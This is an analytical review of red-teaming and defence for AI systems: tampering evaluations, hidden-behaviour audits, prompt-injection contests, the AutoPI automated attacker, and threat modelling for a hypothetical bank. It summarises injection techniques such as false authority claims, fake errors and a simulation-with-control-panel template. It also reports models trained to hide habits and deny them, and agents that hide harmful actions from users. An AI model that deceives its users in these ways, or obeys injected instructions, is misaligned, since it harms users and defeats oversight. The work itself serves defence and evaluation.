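Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much more a test finds when testers can change the model. They applied eight methods meant to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a small language model, then tried to recover it. The original model answered 70 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would score about 25 percent. After treatment with the method that had the best overall score, the model answered 26 percent correctly. The best of five attacks that altered only the input raised this to 28 percent, while the best of six that altered the model raised it to 66 percent. Altering the model recovered most of the knowledge after seven of the eight methods. The eighth held the score to 36 percent but badly reduced the model's fluency.

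This gap measures the value of being able to change the model, not of white-box access as a whole, because some of the input attacks already used the model's gradients. Changing the model is a realistic threat if a company publishes its parameters, offers fine-tuning to customers or has a copy stolen, but a stranger can't do it by emailing the bank's assistant. Testers can still use fine-tuning to judge the risk from strangers. It generally recovered more than the best input attack did, so Che and colleagues suggest using it as a cautious estimate of what future input attacks might achieve.

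Evidence is mixed on whether deeper access helps testers find hidden behaviour. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's parameters and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found less benefit in a larger experiment, reported in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the habit 35.5 percent of the time. The best black-box tool, which generated many varied openings and let the model continue them as raw text, raised the rate to 58.0 percent. No tool that examined the model's internals did as well, and one lowered the rate to 22.3 percent.

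Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator sometimes neglected a useful tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from its output. A human expert might have got more from the same access. The best tool also required control over how the model receives text, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. The experiment therefore supports spending on better questions before internal access, but it doesn't show that internal access is useless to skilled testers.

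Goyal and colleagues varied access, the number of queries and computing power together on three tasks. More queries helped much more than deeper access when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. The bank's testers face a similar problem when they estimate how often an altered payment gets through, because both estimates depend on the model's outputs.

Deeper access mattered most when the developer might cheat. Cen and Alur argued that a model's answers to queries are guaranteed to reflect how it would behave in practice. Goyal and colleagues dropped that assumption and had an imaginary developer sometimes return the model's answer to a different input. A detector that saw only the final answers had an AUC of about 50, no better than chance, however much data it had. On average, AUC rose by 8 points when the detector also saw the score behind each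 answer, and by another 11 when it also saw data from inside the model.

In the third task, detectors judged whether a language model was lying. Detectors trained on 3,000 examples without internal data reached an AUC of 90. With data from one internal layer, they reached 92 with 100 examples, and further layers added little. But on kinds of lies that the detectors hadn't trained on, AUC fell from 99 to 67, even with full access and the most data. None of the three tasks involved attacking a model, and the first two used very small classifiers, so the results tell us more about which questions need access than about how many security flaws access would reveal.

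Governments have tested models with much deeper access than most buyers can offer. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and model versions with some guardrails removed. It also switched off selected protections so testers could examine the others separately. VentureBeat credits this access with the most important findings about ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product that acts on a user's behalf. But the institute worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025, according to CyberScoop, so time and expertise may explain as much of its success as access does.

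### Contests with hundreds of attackers

A public contest keeps black-box access but brings in many more people. Gray Swan, a security company, runs such contests on a platform called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model for every kind of forbidden behaviour.

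The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. A single query succeeded for 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries were enough for nearly all of them on most models. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the test shows how fast an attacker with a good collection of attacks would succeed, but not how fast a beginner would.

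*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a late-2025 contest that covered only instructions hidden in outside material. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

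The prize money works out at about 15 cents per attempt, but most of the cost came from building realistic scenarios, running the models and judging the results. A bank that wanted its own contest would also have to show strangers a convincing copy of its assistant.

Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. That claim is too strong, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and an expert could do better. The contest may also have missed whole kinds of attack, since the organisers chose where participants could place their text.

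Contests are especially good at finding the few people with an unusual idea. One attack template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 recorded versions came from one participant, so a team of two hired testers might never have thought of the template.

A buyer can also learn from contests on other companies' models, provided those models were hard to break. Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. The organisers published only 95 attacks, all on Qwen and none effective against the commercial models. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and shared the full collection with the British and American government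 institutes.

### Why two success rates disagree

Participants broke all 13 models in the 2025 contest, but that would also be true if each model had failed only once. The success rate per attempt shows the differences between models much better, ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus can seem almost immune if judged by that rate alone, yet participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

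The success rate per attempt falls if more beginners join a contest, even though the model hasn't changed. The share of models or scenarios broken can rise but not fall as attempts accumulate. The success rate is more useful for the bank's fraud classifier, and the share of scenarios broken is more useful for its email assistant.

Neither measure shows how the weaknesses are distributed. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios. They broke 13, so either some scenarios were much harder than others or participants concentrated on a few.

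Successes against each model also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Participants therefore hadn't run out of attacks that worked, but they may not have kept finding new flaws. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but a participant could still score repeatedly by rewording one good attack.

### What Gray Swan changed in October 2026

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with another contest on hidden instructions. The prizes total $300,000, more than seven times the prize money of the 2025 contest. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that new scenarios would appear every week until November 2. Participants attack agents inside isolated test environments, and a person must direct every agent throughout.

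The relaunch responds to a shortage of capable testers. In 2024, the leading contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading chatbots to break their rules. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker may have to plant text on a website or in a forum where the agent will find it. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this. The new Arena therefore offers permanent challenges for beginners and certificates, and it invites the best performers to do paid testing work.

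Gray Swan also runs private contests in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without their guardrails. A private contest suits a company that can't show its system to the public, but it loses some of the variety that makes a contest worthwhile.

### An attacker that works through a catalogue

Software can make far more attempts than a hired team, but it often repeats itself, as GPT-Red did in early training. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents AutoPI, an automated attacker designed to avoid this. It follows a catalogue that sorts injections by how an attacker writes the text. The catalogue has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, including false claims of authority, fake error messages and switches to another language.

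For each scenario, AutoPI first tries one standard attack. A language model then writes a short injection for every sub-technique. When one fails, a judging model reads the record of the attempt and explains why, and the first model writes up to three variants that use the same sub-technique. AutoPI stops at the first success and makes at most 529 tries per scenario. It needs no training and no access to the attacked model's parameters. But it uses feedback on whether each attack worked and which tools the agent used, so the bank would have to run it on a test copy.

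Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with other attackers on 949 AgentDojo scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target model. PIMiner uses a library of strategies learned from earlier attacks, and CtH trains its attacker against increasingly robust models. The success rates in the table are for similar amounts of computing, including training. The technique counts come from longer runs, which gave PIMiner and CtH extra tries.

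| Attacker | Tries per scenario for the success rate | Scenarios broken (%) | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Sub-techniques that worked, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, whole catalogue | 529 | 42.9 | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, refining the standard attack only | 601 | 68.2 | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3 | 22 | 48 |
| CtH | 41 | 84.1 | 21 | 38 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search but used far fewer techniques. More than 99 percent of CtH's successes included a claim of authority. A bank that compared only success rates would choose CtH. It might then fix how its assistant responds to false claims of authority and believe it had solved most of the problem.

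### Why coverage is the better measure

An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a model is only as robust as its response to the technique it handles worst. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the model withstands a determined attacker who uses only techniques from class c. If a test covers only the classes in S, out of all classes C, then

min over c in S of R_c ≥ min over c in C of R_c.

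However many attempts it makes within S, the test can therefore overstate the model's robustness. In Google's testing of Gemini 3.8 Flash, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, the model withstood a general automated attacker in 60 percent of scenarios, with 150 tries each, but in only 36 percent when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker had evidently not explored that technique thoroughly.

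The less informative test can even produce more successes. In experiments with ASPIRE, another automated attacker, a search that only refined earlier successes broke 45.5 percent of scenarios and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only looked for new ones broke 40.0 percent and found 81. The second search gives developers more to fix and, as the PIPETTE experiments suggest, more useful attacks to train on.

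AutoPI's coverage figures need some caution, because the same catalogue guides its search and scores the result. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that ignored the catalogue, AutoPI did better on the harder scenarios but not on all of them. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios and CtH broke 5, too few successes to rank the two attackers.

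The catalogue can't include techniques that nobody has described, and AutoPI tries only one sub-technique at a time, whereas real attackers often combine several. Coverage also counts a technique that works once the same as one that works every day. Coverage is a better measure of how thoroughly testers searched than of the bank's risk, so the bank also needs the success rate for each technique.

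AutoPI's measure counts only techniques that worked, so a test with no successes scores zero however many techniques it tried. If the bank's test finds no successful attack, the testers should instead report every technique they tried and the number of tries for each. With 2,000 emails, they could send one version of each sub-technique for 15 attack goals, or run the full search with variants for only three.

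Automated searches are quick to repeat after an update. AutoPI's full search of a scenario takes about five minutes on one AI chip, at about 0.6 seconds per try, though using a supplier's model may add fees. Human testers can then concentrate on ideas missing from the catalogue. The overlap between their findings and the program's could also be used to make a rough capture-recapture estimate of the total number of flaws.

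### Comparing the options

Few sellers publish prices, so the costs in the table are rough judgements relative to one ordinary black-box engagement.

| Option | What it can show | What it misses | Relative cost | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box engagement | Attacks that work from outside on the tested version | Rare flaws, untried strategies and most causes | The baseline | Low |
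| White-box access | Failures under stronger attacks, and sometimes their causes | How easily an outsider would find the same failure | Higher, because it needs specialists and secure facilities | High if testers can copy the parameters, lower through a controlled interface |
| Access to documents and data | Poisoned data, gaps in earlier tests and careless development | How the finished model behaves | Slightly higher, mostly in staff time | Moderate to high, depending on trade secrets and customer data |
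| Permission to fine-tune | Abilities that training suppressed but didn't remove | Whether someone who can't change the model could reach them | Higher | High, because testers may create a dangerous version |
| Public contest | Unusual attacks from hundreds of people | Confidential systems and anything outside the organisers' scenarios | Much higher for one company, less if sponsors share it | High, because strangers see the system and learn which attacks work |
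| Automated attacker | Which known techniques work, with a repeat after every update | New techniques and flaws outside its search | Low per try, after the initial setup | Low if the company runs it privately and protects the records |

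## Should threat modelling and testing come before automated defences?

Even a cheap test takes money and time that an organisation could spend on defences. Testing first makes sense if the results would often change what the organisation buys. The imaginary bank can get an early idea of whether they would by writing a short threat model for its fraud classifier.

### A threat model for the fraud classifier

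The bank begins by listing its assets. The most important is the money it has to refund when someone pays with a stolen card. It also wants to protect honest customers' ability to pay, the payment records that train the classifier, and the classifier's parameters. The parameters matter mainly because criminals could use them to help steal money.

The bank then lists possible attackers, what they know and the cheapest way for each to succeed. Each route calls for a different test.

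| Attacker | What they know | Cheapest route | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of stolen card numbers | Whether each payment went through | Vary the amount and the shop until a payment passes | Black-box attack on a copy of the system that blocks each card after its first decline |
| Gang with malware on customers' phones | Customers' payment histories, and roughly how the bank uses them | Imitate each customer's usual payments | Grey-box attack on the copy, with invented histories and one try per card |
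| Caller posing as a customer | The customer's personal details and card number | Persuade call-centre staff to lift the card's limits | Test calls to the call centre |
| Gang with its own accounts | That undisputed payments become training data | Make odd payments for months, then repeat the pattern with stolen cards | Retrain a copy on records with planted payments and count how many it takes |
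| Dishonest employee | The rules, the threshold and perhaps the parameters | Add certain cards to a list that skips the checks | Find out who can change that list without a second person's approval |

Adversarial training could help against the first two attackers, who rely on evasion, but not against the other three. The employee could use the model's parameters to design a perfect evasion, but editing a list is easier.

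Next, the bank estimates how profitable each route is for a fraudster. In the earlier example, an attempt to evade the classifier earned an average of $60. Suppose phoning the call centre costs $130, including the card details, and one call in five gets a limit lifted, letting the caller take $2,000. The average profit is then $270 per call. Hardening the classifier would protect the less profitable route and might drive more fraudsters to the phone.

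But a person can make perhaps 20 calls a day, while software can submit thousands of payments, so evasion may still cost the bank more in total. The bank can check this in its own records. If 120 of 200 past frauds followed a call to lift a limit, it should start with the call centre.

### The case for analysing first

Researchers usually describe an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy only in relation to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a threat model must cover every component of the system. An attacker who knows the model perfectly but not how the system prepares its inputs has only limited knowledge of the system. Google relied on this kind of limited knowledge when it added a secret scrambling step to Gmail's file-type detector.

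An attack can also succeed without the model making a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack that exploited the resizing of images before classification. The resized image showed something different from the original, and the model correctly labelled the resized image. Training that model to resist altered images would not have helped.

They also want threat models to include costs. Two other researchers, Biggio and Roli, had recommended that designers model the attacker, simulate the attack and then build a defence if the attack does serious harm. Apruzzese and colleagues keep that order but add a comparison of costs at each step:

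1. The designer compares what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost, to judge how likely it is.
2. A simulated attack shows the damage. Damage and likelihood together give the risk.
3. The designer compares the risk with the cost of a defence, including its upkeep.

A very damaging attack may not justify a defence if nobody is likely to attempt it. Human effort is often the hardest cost to estimate, and research papers tend to leave it out. In the discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos said that the expensive part for a criminal business is building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious traces, rather than computing an adversarial example.

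Raff and colleagues recommend the same order to governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. Employees or an outside specialist should first list the organisation's models and the plausible attacks on each. The organisation can then harden the models at highest risk and reduce other risks by changing how people use and update the models. Analysis can also make hardening cheaper. In work that Raff and colleagues cite on malware detection and image recognition, knowledge of the particular problem led to stronger defences at a lower total cost. But they acknowledge that academics have done little work on any part of this strategy.

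*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws similar conclusions from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. Its first lesson is that testers should start with the harm an attack could do and work backwards to the ways of causing it, considering what the system can do and where people use it. For example, hiding instructions in base64, which represents data as a string of ordinary characters, would waste the testers' time if the model is too small to read it. The setting matters as much as the model, since the same model is much more dangerous summarising patients' records than helping someone write stories.

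Testers who start from the potential harm often find flaws outside the model. In one operation, the team examined an AI service that processed videos and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could reach the service's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. Hardening the AI model would not have fixed this flaw.

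In another operation, the team combined several weaknesses. It used handwritten prompt injections first to find out which internal functions the system had, and then to make the system write a script that used those functions to leak private data. The team found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. A developer who had trained the model only against gradient-based attacks would not have prepared for this one.

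These lessons come from people whose job is testing and who chose their own examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often their findings changed a product team's choice of defence, or compare the tested products with others. They also don't recommend finishing all the analysis before adding any defences. To make its Phi-3 language models safer, Microsoft alternated between attacking and repairing them, because a repair can introduce new risks.

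### The case for defending first

A threat model covers only the attacks its authors think of, and even methods designed for AI miss a lot. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods at a small or medium-sized company whose software uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Nine of those risks were relevant.

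Two of the methods identified threats in four of the nine categories, and the third identified threats in three. The third method missed prompt injection, although the software reads text from outsiders. None of the methods identified the risk of giving a model too much freedom to act, or of relying on flawed components from suppliers.

This was a single system, and a missed category doesn't prove that the software had a flaw of that kind. But an existing checklist contained five relevant categories that all three methods had missed, so anyone writing a threat model should at least compare it with such a list. The analysis still helped the company. Seven of its developers reviewed the results, and one wrote that, on their own, they wouldn't have noticed the risk of leaking data through cloud services.

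General methods can do even worse on AI. STRIDE, a widely used method from Microsoft, sorts threats into six kinds, such as tampering and impersonation. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) ran Microsoft's STRIDE tool on two programs deliberately built with known flaws. One was an imitation bank with an AI customer-support assistant. The tool's list of threats covered 39 of the 70 known flaws, but none of the 10 that involved the AI assistant.

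The researchers' own tool, which uses the language model GPT-5, covered 65 of the 70, including all 10 AI flaws. This is the most favourable figure, because it combines the results from two sets of instructions for the imitation bank. With only a diagram of the bank, the tool covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws, compared with 58 in the combined result. Neither tool was penalised for listing threats that matched no known flaw, so the longer list may take more work to sort through. Still, software like this could make a first threat model cheaper and more complete, which weakens the complaints that analysis misses things and takes too long.

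One argument for skipping the analysis is that an organisation could run an automated attack tool and train on whatever works, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, without guessing in advance which attacks matter. Microsoft's team uses its free tool PyRIT to generate many versions of an attack and score the responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it covers far more possibilities than people could by hand.

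But people still have to choose the tool's goals and where it can attack. For example, OpenAI let GPT-Red alter the text an agent reads but not how the agent's tools work. A program that attacks only the bank's classifier won't reveal that the call centre is easier to fool. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that they needed people to decide which risks matter most and to plan attacks across several parts of a system.

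A better argument for defending first is that threat modelling and testing take time. A large test can take months, and criminals can attack before the bank has even finished its threat model. If a protection costs almost nothing and the bank will probably need it whatever the analysis finds, postponing it is hard to justify.

### Defences that need no prior analysis

A defence can come first if it is cheap, easy to reverse and useful against many kinds of attacker. The bank can require a second proof of identity when staff log in, install software updates promptly and record its models' inputs and actions. It can hide the classifier's scores from outsiders and remove any tools that the email assistant never uses. Updating FFmpeg would have protected Microsoft's video service even if nobody had foreseen the attack.

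Some hardening also falls into this group. A company that buys access to a language model can choose one the supplier has already trained against prompt injection, though it should check that the model still performs well on ordinary tasks.

Before a company can start adversarial training on its own model, someone has to decide which changes the training attacks may make and how large they may be. Those limits amount to a threat model, even if a developer copies them from an image benchmark without thinking about it. Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware detector gained almost nothing from training on the wrong attacks. Google's researchers working on Gmail decided which attackers they wanted to stop before choosing a defence.

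Other automated defences involve similar implicit decisions. A guard classifier needs a description of what to block, and CaMeL needs policies on where an agent may send information. A company can install either with default settings, but those settings are based on someone else's assumptions about the attacker.

### When testing first is worth the cost

For an expensive defence, the bank can calculate whether to test first. Suppose hardening the fraud classifier costs $400,000, including the cost of the extra mistakes it causes. Hardening prevents $1,000,000 of losses if fraudsters mainly evade the classifier, and nothing if they mainly use another route, such as the call centre. The break-even formula requires a known rate of evasion, but the bank has only a probability, q, that evasion is the main route. For $60,000, it can buy a threat model and a test that together establish whether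 it is.

If the bank does neither, it gains nothing and spends nothing. If it hardens at once, its average gain in dollars is

1,000,000q − 400,000.

If it tests first and hardens only when evasion turns out to matter, its average gain is

q × (1,000,000 − 400,000) − 60,000 = 600,000q − 60,000.

At q = 30 percent, hardening without testing first costs $400,000 and prevents an average of $300,000 in losses, so the bank loses $100,000 on average. Testing first gives the bank a 30 percent chance of a $600,000 gain, which is worth $180,000 on average, or $120,000 after paying for the test. The table compares this with a much lower and a much higher probability.

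| Probability that evasion matters | Do neither | Harden at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | −$350,000 | −$30,000 |
| 30% | $0 | −$100,000 | $120,000 |
| 90% | $0 | $500,000 | $480,000 |

Testing first is better than doing neither if the expected benefit, $600,000q, is more than the test's $60,000 price, which is true when q is above 10 percent. Compared with hardening at once, testing first saves the bank $400,000 if evasion doesn't matter. The expected saving, $400,000(1 − q), is more than the price of the test when q is below 85 percent. The bank should therefore test first if q is between 10 and 85 percent, harden at once if q is higher and do neither if it is lower. The range is so wide that a rough guess at q is usually enough.

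An unreliable test narrows it. Let d be the chance that the test points to evasion when evasion matters, and f the chance that it does so when evasion doesn't matter. The average gain from testing first becomes

600,000qd − 400,000(1 − q)f − 60,000.

With d at 80 percent and f at 10 percent, the gain at q = 30 percent falls from $120,000 to $56,000, and testing first is the best choice only if q is between about 19 and 62 percent. With d at 50 percent and f at 20 percent, the bank would lose $26,000 by testing at q = 30 percent, and the range shrinks to about 37 to 42 percent. The bank is unlikely to know q that precisely, so it might as well decide without such a poor test.

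The bank can improve d by paying for more tries and more varied attacks. But a test that only attacks the classifier will probably have a high f, because skilled testers often find some way past a classifier whether or not criminals would bother. Estimates of the fraudsters' profits and records of past fraud help the bank judge which weaknesses criminals would exploit. It therefore makes sense to buy the threat model and the test together. The two also overlap, since OWASP's testing manual puts planning, reconnaissance and mapping before any attack.

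Another drawback of testing first is the delay. Suppose the $1,000,000 is a year's losses, spread evenly, and testing takes three months. If evasion matters, the bank loses $250,000 during the test. The average gain from testing first at q = 30 percent falls to $45,000, and the value of q above which hardening at once is the better choice falls from 85 percent to about 52 percent. A bank that is already losing money to obvious evasion should therefore not wait for a long test.

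On the other hand, these calculations leave out anything else the analysis might find. When evasion isn't the main route, the bank may discover a cheaper repair, such as calling customers back before lifting a limit. At q = 30 percent, a repair worth $200,000 after costs would add $140,000 to the average gain from a reliable test.

### What studies of threat modelling have found

The best evidence on threat modelling in a working organisation comes from *The Battle for New York* (2018). Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught a method called Center of Gravity to 25 people, 37 percent of the staff, at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. None of them had used threat modelling at work. Until then, the organisation had relied mainly on commercial security products that met city and industry guidelines, so it had in effect put defences in place before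 modelling threats.

Center of Gravity, originally a military method, starts with an objective and the asset that everything else depends on. Users work out what that asset does, what it needs and what could stop it from working. They then consider who or what could exploit each weakness, and write a defence plan. Each participant attended a one-hour class and then had up to an hour to apply the method to their own job, which took 37 minutes on average.

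Together they proposed 147 measures. By their own account, 33 percent were new, 31 percent improved on existing protections and 36 percent were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would deal with the threats they described, but only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. After 30 days, 20 participants were still using ideas from the method in their daily work.

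Stevens and colleagues then examined 120 days of records for three of the measures that the organisation had adopted:

- Staff had added a second login step to 80 accounts. It stopped attackers from abroad from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
- Staff had installed 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring. The sensors detected 541 intrusion attempts, 194 of which the organisation's software rated as critical or high in severity.
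- The organisation had invited 17 outside researchers to test a public website for 24 hours. They found three unknown flaws, which staff then repaired.

These benefits took about two hours of each participant's time. But the study had no control group, because the researchers couldn't run a comparative experiment in an organisation in daily operation. The participants volunteered, and the leaders who judged the plans worked for the same organisation. Sensors on any unmonitored computers might also have detected intrusions, so the 541 attempts don't measure how much threat modelling helped in choosing the right computers.

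Both sides of the argument about order can use these results. The second login step was standard advice, and adopting it earlier, without any analysis, would have stopped the same five takeovers. But the city hadn't adopted it, despite following the security standards that applied to it, and the analysis showed staff which basic protections were missing. None of the three measures involved protecting a machine learning model, so the study can't show whether threat modelling leads to better decisions about hardening one.

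Most other studies examine how well people carry out the analysis, not whether it leads to better protection. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 students use STRIDE and measured how many valid threats they found per hour and how accurate their results were. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the study concluded that the work is fairly slow and often misses threats. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared two versions of the method, mostly with pairs of students. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) sets out an experiment on whether those two aids help people check a list of threats. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues studied large Dutch organisations in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), and noted that few studies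 had looked at how people use threat modelling in practice.

Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment comparing teams that start with threat modelling and testing against teams that start with automated defences, either for machine learning systems or for ordinary software. Such experiments are possible in this field. *Beyond Automation* (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration-testing study, paired them mainly by experience and randomly assigned one person in each pair to work with a language model and the other to work without one.
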